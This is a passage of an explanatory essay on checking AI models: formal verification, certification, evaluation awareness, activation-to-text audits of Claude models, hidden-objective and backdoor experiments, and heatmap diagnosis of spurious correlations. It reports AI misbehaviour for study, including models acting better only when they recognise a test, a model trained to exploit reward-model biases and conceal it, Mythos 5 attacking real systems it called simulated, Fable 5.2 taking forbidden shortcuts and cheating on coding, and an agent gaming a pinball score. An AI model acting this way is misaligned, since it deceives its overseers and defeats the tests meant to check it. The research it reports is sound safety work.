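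The solver first works out limits for each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and the second between 0 and 0.4, so f is at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2. This limit is too low to prove the property, because it combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, and these never occur together. The solver then considers two cases. When the second neuron is at zero, f equals t, which is at least 0.6. When it is active, f equals 2 − t, which is also at least 0.6. The light stays on in both cases, so the property holds. If each input can move by 0.3, the property fails, and the solver can return the counterexample (0.2, 0.2), where f is 0.4.

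Each split settles one neuron, so 300 undecided neurons could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. There is probably no shortcut that always works, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is also NP-complete for ReLU networks. Finding one is at least as hard as solving a standard type of logic puzzle whose clues each have a form like "a or b or c is true".

Such a puzzle can be turned into a network whose inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clue "a or b or c", the neuron relu(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if the clue is broken and 0 otherwise. If a clue contains "not a", 1 − a replaces a. Inputs between 0 and 1 could satisfy the clues without being true or false, so two more neurons for each input compute relu(a) − 2·relu(a − ½), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs from 0 to 1 makes all these quantities zero.

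In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) used 100 puzzles of this type, with known answers, to check the verification tools. Three of the seven tools got all of them right. The competition also included networks for practical tasks. Below are the results on some of them for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Properties settled |
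|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying images with a small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Classifying images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify, partly because some of its properties allowed only one pixel to change, and partly because the organisers of the two harder tasks had removed the properties that a simple method could prove. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. The transformers in the competition, the closest to a chatbot in design, had only two or three layers.

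The closest work to verifying a chatbot tested tiny classifiers that check sentences for a chatbot. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and each property covers a box around the numbers for several versions of the same sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties and found 647 of them false. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

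Solvers can also make mistakes. The designers of one test hid a counterexample in each of its 50 problems, yet one tool reported 12 of the properties as proven and another reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the test. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. They hope solvers will eventually have to supply proofs that can be checked separately.

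Formal verification can prove that a network has a given property without anyone understanding the network, so it is an exception to the claim that checking requires comprehension. But a person still has to specify the right property. A network that recognises hospitals by their metal tokens can be perfectly robust to small changes in the pixels, so a proof of robustness would not reveal the problem.

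Without knowing anything about the pneumonia networks, doctors could have specified a useful property to check, that changing an illness from "no" to "yes" never lowers the predicted risk. This check would have caught the error about asthma, and the one about chest pain if they had included it in the list of illnesses. Doctors can write such a property because the inputs have meanings. Nobody knows how to write "ignore which hospital this is" as a condition on pixels, especially when most regions of the image reveal the hospital.

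### Certifying critical systems

Long before deep networks, engineers had procedures for software whose failure could kill people. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software, and ISO 26262 is one for car electronics.

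DO-178C requires tests of each condition that contributes to a decision. The bank's rule refuses people who have large debts or incomes below €20,000, so a tester can change the income alone and see the decision change, then do the same with the debt. A trained network's code contains no such conditions, so a few inputs might run every line of it and reveal almost nothing about what the network learned. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no certification method existed for machine learning software.

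Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on certification and explainable AI for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. According to one expert, ordinary software testing relies on two assumptions. The first is that a competent programmer wrote the program, so its errors won't be completely unpredictable. The second is that testers can sort inputs into groups that the program treats alike, so one test is enough for each group. With the bank's rule, a refusal at €15,000 is good evidence of a refusal at €14,000. A network has no programmer in this sense, and nobody knows in advance which inputs it treats alike. A robustness proof does identify one such group, the inputs within ε, but the group is very small.

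Most of the experts didn't think explanations fill this gap. Several had used them to find errors during development, but they didn't think explanations could provide assurance that a system was safe. Two pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation of a network may be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest.

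Another expert suggested that certifiers approve a system if they expect it to reduce the number of people hurt, rather than check it against fixed limits. On this view, a self-driving car deserves approval if it causes fewer injuries than human drivers, even if no one can explain its decisions.

### Trusting a model on its record

Doctors already accept some treatments on the evidence of clinical trials even when nobody knows the mechanism, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019. They gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone found out how it works. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong, which is a good reason to prefer a trial to an explanation. If a hospital will give patients a drug it can't explain, it seems inconsistent to refuse a more accurate diagnosis because it can't explain how a network reached it.

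Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a related argument about computer simulations, which may also be too long for anyone to follow. They base trust on reliability, so people can be justified in believing a result if the process that produced it is usually right. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a large share are highly accurate. He thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction, or at least that it will be close.

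This is a strong objection, because being unable to explain a model is a weak reason to reject one that has done well in a good trial. But a test on old records isn't a trial. In a trial of the pneumonia model, doctors would follow its advice for a randomly chosen half of the patients, then compare the deaths in the two halves. This would measure what happens to asthmatic patients sent home on the model's advice, which the records could not show. The 1990s project did plan a clinical trial, but its researchers thought the neural networks too risky to include.

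A trial could also miss the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 10,000 patients, including 500 with asthma, and the model raises deaths among those 500 from 25 to 100. If it prevents 100 deaths among the other patients, there are 25 fewer deaths overall and the model looks like a success. Researchers would find the harm only if they counted asthmatic patients separately, so they would again need some idea of where to look, as they do in drug trials.

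Past reliability is a good reason to trust a system as long as new cases resemble the old ones. People respond to aspirin in much the same way from year to year, but a hospital can buy a new scanner at any time. Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department and inpatient wards at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, and that a network could always tell their scans apart. A network that relied on this difference could become less accurate as soon as the hospital moved the scanners, and its good record would not have revealed the risk.

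Tests can also miss rare failures. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n. So if the shop owner tries 3,000 conversations with the chatbot and finds no false promise of a refund, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the chatbot makes fewer than one such promise per 1,000 conversations. That is probably good enough for a shop, even though it allows up to 100 false promises a month among 100,000 customers. If a failure kills people and must happen less than once in a million uses, the same confidence requires three million uses under realistic conditions without a failure.

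People also have to find out when the model was wrong. Biologists can measure a protein's structure and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the bank's model can reject good customers for years while its record on approved loans looks excellent. The bank could learn more by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, but it would lose money on those who didn't repay.

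All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That is safe to assume of aspirin and the pneumonia networks, but less safe for recent language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

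## Checking models that can recognise a test

Suppose the shop owner's chatbot recognises 90 percent of the 3,000 trial conversations as tests and makes no false promises in those. In every 100 other conversations, it makes one false promise. The owner will find about three false promises in the trial, while 3,000 real customers would get about 30. If the chatbot recognised every trial conversation as a test, the owner would find none, and another 3,000 trials wouldn't help.

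Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Evaluation awareness makes a model's test record weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because a chatbot that is honest only with testers can have the same perfect record as one that is honest with everyone. To tell them apart, people have to look inside the networks or at conversations that the chatbots don't recognise as tests.

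Developers rely heavily on such records. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. The scores also help the company decide whether to release the model.

### Better or worse behaviour in tests

Early evidence suggested that models behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts that in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found that reasoning about being tested made a model take fewer covert actions. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says that removing such reasoning made covert behaviour more common and adding it had the opposite effect. Awareness of testing rose during training even though the researchers had left out examples that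 mentioned testing. Hobbhahn expects anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to see the same rise.

Google DeepMind's researchers, whom Gravity7 also quotes, found that Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. The effect "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". When Gemini treated a scenario in its reasoning as a puzzle or a hacking competition, it took more unethical actions.

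*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open-weight models, used simple classifiers to find signs of test awareness in the models' activations, then strengthened or weakened those signs. This changed how the models behaved in safety tests, and the effect differed from model to model. So if testers know that a model recognised a test, they can't tell from that alone whether its score is too good or too bad.

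Scores for ability can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). He expects auditors to need new techniques, such as examining a model's internals.

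### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder turns activations into a list of entries that somebody must label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the list with ordinary text. The method uses two modules, both made from copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record x, the list of numbers in its residual stream at one layer and one token. They call this whole list an activation.
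2. The first module, the activation verbalizer, receives x in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The second module, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and turns it back into a list of numbers, x̂.
4. Training adjusts both modules to make the error |x − x̂|² small.

The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between x̂ and x. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because words can't change by tiny amounts as numbers can. Training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to small reconstruction errors.

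Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, since they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They measured the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on the summaries gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

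A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In the earlier two-neuron network, a cat was (1, 0) and the average of cat, car and boat was (0, 0), so guessing the average for a cat gives an error of 1. Suppose the verbalizer describes the cat as "a lion", and the reconstructor turns that into (0.9, 0.1). The error is 0.02, so this false description scores 0.98.

Real descriptions go wrong in much the same way. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common and stayed about as common throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers found this by comparing the descriptions with the text. They can't use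 that comparison to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, which is the kind of claim auditors most need to check.

The two modules could also have developed a private code, in which the descriptions don't have the meaning a reader would give them. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to matter. Still, the method can guarantee less than is implied by the subtitle of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

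Better evidence comes from editing a description and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

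In another trial, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activation to match, the model gave odd answers more often than after a random adjustment. The descriptions had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer.

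### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of another language. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. These examples strongly support the researchers' suspicion, because anyone can read them without trusting the descriptions.

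In another case, the testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, and found an early answer ending in 91 that outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

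Evaluation awareness was harder to confirm. One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a simulated company where an engineer plans to replace it, and lets it discover that the engineer is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and the reasoning it wrote in one run contained no suspicion of a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Neither the training data nor the conversation text could show whether that description was accurate.

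The researchers therefore tested whether the signs of awareness appeared where they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any token's description referred to a test. This makes false alarms likely. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, the method would flag about 5 percent of responses. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

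On evaluations, the method flagged more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of 16 cases. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Flags became more common when the researchers shifted the activations towards those produced by a prompt announcing a test, and less common when they shifted them in the opposite direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, flags became less common or stayed level in all eleven, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

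The flags can't show how often the model recognises a test. On the blackmail test, more responses mentioned testing openly than the method flagged, because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the flags only to compare one evaluation or condition with another. The flags are still good evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit something its activations represent, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

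### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can also try the method on a model whose fault they already know. Earlier researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The researchers then taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, Haiku would add chocolate to recipes because one of the listed biases was a preference for chocolate.

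Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model encoded knowledge of the biases as a documented phenomenon; noticing an individual bias, such as the one for chocolate, wasn't enough. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably achieved with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the model to produce an odd recipe and then found a description that linked it to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases like the one for chocolate but didn't reliably help agents find the cause.

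Agents that could search all the training data also did better with the descriptions. But agents with only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well by searching for "reward model", and the descriptions didn't help them further. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to search the later stages of training, where the documents weren't. Knowing which data to search could therefore matter as much as being able to read activations.

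The marking may have favoured the new method. The researchers added credit for evidence from inside the model to an earlier study's marking scheme, because they thought the old scheme undervalued it. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. This objective was probably easier to put into words than many real faults, because the model had learned about it from documents that described it, while the pneumonia networks had no written description of the asthma pattern to learn from.

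### Awareness scores for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now includes measures of this kind in its system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. In November 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card for Mythos 5.2 includes scores for evaluation awareness in transcripts from an automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10.

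A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence was weak, or the model showed awareness that wasn't connected to anything it did. Scores of 6 or higher mean the evidence connected awareness to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

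The 43 percent figure does not establish that Mythos 5.2 behaved well in that share of the audit only because it recognised a test. The choice in question could be as minor as how to word a refusal, and awareness could have made the behaviour worse. cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The card's confusing wording and missing results also make it unclear how common awareness was.

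Without an estimate of the effect of awareness, a reader can't correct the audit's results. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds serious misconduct in 10, all of them among the 570 that scored below 6. If the other 430 would have shown misconduct at the same rate without awareness, the total would be about 18, which would hardly change the conclusion. But extreme scenarios are probably easier to recognise as tests, and may also be the most likely to produce misconduct. The true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 440.

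Researchers can measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that awareness and running the test again. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and that the effect on its behaviour was modest. This result is reassuring about Mythos Preview but may not hold for later models.

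*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs in one test environment. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, so its low cheating rate on traps may come partly from recognising them. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

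### What Anthropic's risk ratings rest on

System cards inform a broader judgement of how dangerous a company's models are. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering the period to mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the rating had been "very low" in February.

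Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change in the alignment risk rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Analysis of Mythos 5's internals had already produced worrying evidence. According to that model's June system card, of which *Claude Fable 5* is an unofficial copy, the analysis indicated that the model registered some reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. This evidence helped explain the behaviour, but in late July Anthropic still rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, the same underlying model, as very low.

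Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also draws on past experience with an older model, Fable 5. It argues partly that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Three weeks after the card came out, Anthropic raised its overall rating.

Anthropic also relies on safeguards that work without anyone understanding the network. An earlier risk report by the company lists monitoring of how its staff use the coding tool Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. These can limit the damage from a model with a hidden objective, provided somebody recognises the damage in time.

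Models can also become too good for behavioural tests to measure their further progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that Anthropic kept its rating for risks from automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best tests had reached this limit.

Outsiders have also questioned how much anyone can conclude from the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it marked its agreement as "Uncertain", partly because artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he calls such assessments "a function of vibes", since the company gathers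 a lot of data and then makes a judgement.

At present, internal evidence seems most useful for deciding how far to trust a behavioural test. A pass is more trustworthy if the model's internals show no sign that it recognised the test. If there are such signs, testers need to use a more realistic test or measure how recognition affects the model's behaviour.

### Comparing tests with ordinary use

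OpenAI has tried a method that doesn't require examining a model's internals. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

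Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective raised its success rate substantially, while giving it a false objective lowered the rate. This fits the Gemini findings and also peralice's result, since the line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating also gave the benchmark's purpose. A score that records only whether a model recognised a test may therefore omit the more important fact of what the model thought the test measured.

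OpenAI is starting to track how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. For common situations, this may be better than reading activations because it measures behaviour directly. But a company can make this comparison only once people are using the model, and situations like the blackmail scenario may be too rare in real use to compare.

Google DeepMind has put more effort into internal evidence. In December 2025, it released what was then the largest open set of tools for examining a model's internals, and it uses them to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state", as VandeHei and Allen report. For Meta's Muse Spark, the available evidence comes from what the model wrote. Apollo found explicit statements of test awareness at the highest rate it had seen, and the model's reasoning mentioned Apollo and METR by name. Nobody can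 rank the companies on these results, because Anthropic counts internal signs connected to a choice, OpenAI measures a difference in success rates, and Apollo counts statements.

A test can still be informative when the model fails it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a test while its reasoning treated them as simulated. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing the systems were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

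## Finding and repairing a model's faults

When a model behaves badly, its developers have to find the cause and correct it. Samek and colleagues argue that they can do this more easily if they understand the model. Their argument combines three claims:

- Understanding a model reveals its weaknesses, including biases in its training data.
- It lets developers choose between models that have the same test score but rely on different features.
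- It makes a model easier to improve, presumably because developers can see what to change.

Claims about finding faults and claims about repairing them need separate evidence, because a developer may discover that a model recognises horses by the wrong feature and still have no good way to stop it from doing so.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to count. Samek and Müller recount that it got about 90 percent of its answers right by watching the questioner's reactions. Researchers now use the horse's name for models that get the right answers by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but has no stable connection to it.

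*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as a list of statistics. Both had excellent test scores on horses, which gave a developer little reason to prefer either.

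The researchers then made heatmaps by relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back to the pixels. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and photographs of other things generally didn't. Samek and Müller explain that the photographs were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, and that the collection's organisers and users had overlooked the tags for years.

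To test the heatmaps, the researchers changed the photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These experiments are better evidence than the heatmaps, because they would not have had these results if the tag didn't matter. They also require no access to the inside of the model, but without the heatmaps nobody would have had much reason to try them.

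The case supports the claims about revealing weaknesses and choosing between models, but it fits slightly awkwardly in an argument about deep networks, because the deep network was the model that recognised the horse.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can examine a heatmap for every photograph in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It shrinks them to a common size, measures how similar they are, and uses this to work out how many groups there are.

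Suppose there are four heatmaps, two with a bright corner and two with a bright horse. Heatmaps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and heatmaps of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. In a simple version of the method, a computer puts these numbers in a matrix A, with zeros on the diagonal, and puts the total of each row on the diagonal of another matrix, D. It then calculates

L = D − A

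and finds the eigenvalues of L, the numbers μ for which Lv = μv for some non-zero list v. Here they are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups. If all four heatmaps had a similarity of 1 to one another, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, and the jump after the first would indicate a single group.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. A person still had to judge which groups were faults. The tag is easy to judge, but hurdles are harder because they are real evidence of a horse at a riding event and useless for a horse in a field.

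SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had added artificial borders to photographs of other shapes. In aeroplane pictures, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this, so the explanations were not enough until a computer sorted them.

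Heatmaps can also reveal odd behaviour that is hard to classify as a fault. Another network learned to play a pinball video game, and after long training its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers looked at those games and found that the network nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. Anyone watching the games could have seen this without a heatmap. The tactic scores very well, but a real pinball machine would have stopped the game.

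### From diagnosis to repair

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that developers use the groups to improve the model or its data. A developer who knows about the tag might suppress the model's use of it, or train the model again so that it learns something else. A very simple classifier shows how different the results can be:

score = 0.3h + 0.7t

Here h is 1 if the photograph shows a horse, t is 1 if it has a tag, and the classifier answers "horse" if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose every horse in the training data has a tag and nothing else does. Then h and t are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. To retrain the classifier, the developer adds a penalty for using the tag, so that training minimises

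error + λ·(weight of t)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lowest total now comes from a weight of 1 for h and 0 for t.

| Photograph | Original | Tag suppressed (0.3h) | Retrained (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 1: horse | 0.3: not a horse | 1: horse |
| Horse without tag | 0.3: not a horse | 0.3: not a horse | 1: horse |
| Car with tag | 0.7: horse | 0: not a horse | 0: not a horse |

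Suppressing the tag stops the classifier from mistaking tagged cars for horses, but it then misses every horse. Retraining corrects both faults. However, the original and retrained classifiers both score perfectly on photographs like those in the training data, so the developer can't tell from the usual test whether the repair worked and has to test on horses without tags or cars with them.

Samek and Müller mention penalties of this kind as a possible use of explanations. With a real network, the developer has to know where the tag is in each photograph. A penalty on the tag also doesn't make the network learn the shape of a horse, and the network might rely more on hurdles instead.

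Developers can also repair a model through its training data. When the researchers who studied chest X-rays made pneumonia equally common at both training hospitals, their network did better on X-rays from Indiana but much worse on the usual test. A developer who went by that test would have undone the repair. The researchers didn't have to understand the network to make this change, because they needed only to know which hospital each image came from.

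In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, examining the model's internals helped researchers identify the half-translated training examples that probably caused its Russian answers. Correcting those examples is an obvious repair.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Finding the horse tag was a single success, and researchers rarely write papers about heatmaps that revealed nothing. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use heatmaps to identify defective image classifiers. The participants mostly failed and relied on the classifiers' predictions instead.

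Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training images and made sure the resulting models relied on them. They then tested scores for parts of the input (as in heatmaps), scores for human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None of these explanations was effective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A tag is probably close to the best case for a heatmap, because it sits in one corner and is easy to recognise. If a heatmap highlights a blurred background, the model could be relying on the blur, the grass or the light.

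They also found false alarms, in which scores for parts of the input suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a fault, and their heatmaps appear to show it in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. A developer who trusts the heatmaps will try to repair 26 models, 18 of which don't have the fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods. It compares the explanations for models that rely on a spurious correlation with those for models that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the fault, even if nobody knew what to look for. This is a fair reply, but a person may still overlook that information. A developer with one faulty model also has no sound copy to compare it with, unless a recent change caused the fault.

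### Audits with and without neurons

Developers who adjust an existing language model still have the earlier version, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron in an adjusted model with the same neuron in the original in their November 2026 study. This section takes the study's numbers from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report.

The researchers collected 68 adjusted models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Some models had learned false facts, and others gave clues about a secret word without revealing it. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. It had no information about the models' training.

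| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 40% |
| Output, and pushing the model further in the main direction of the adjustment | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings of the neurons | 75% |

One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the output. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times, which is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a fault that ordinary testing misses.

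However, 21 of the 35 points between the worst and best results came from intervening in the model and watching what it did, which requires access to the weights but not knowledge of what any part of the model represents. Understanding the neurons added the other 14. The test was also easier than real auditing in one respect, because the researchers knew what each of the 58 models was hiding. The judge, another copy of Opus 5.5, could mark the answers against descriptions of the training.

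Simpler methods often work better than interpretability tools when developers already know what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders frequently do worse than methods trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap's neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. But labelled examples exist only for faults that somebody has already noticed, so interpretability tools are more promising for finding unknown faults, such as the hidden objective in the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

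Finding a fault and removing it can require different information. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models. Backdoors are planted behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger. The researchers used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. They derived one list from questions that Anthropic had used to *detect* backdoors, but it worked no better than random numbers. A list derived from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model with a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

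### Knowledge that survives its removal

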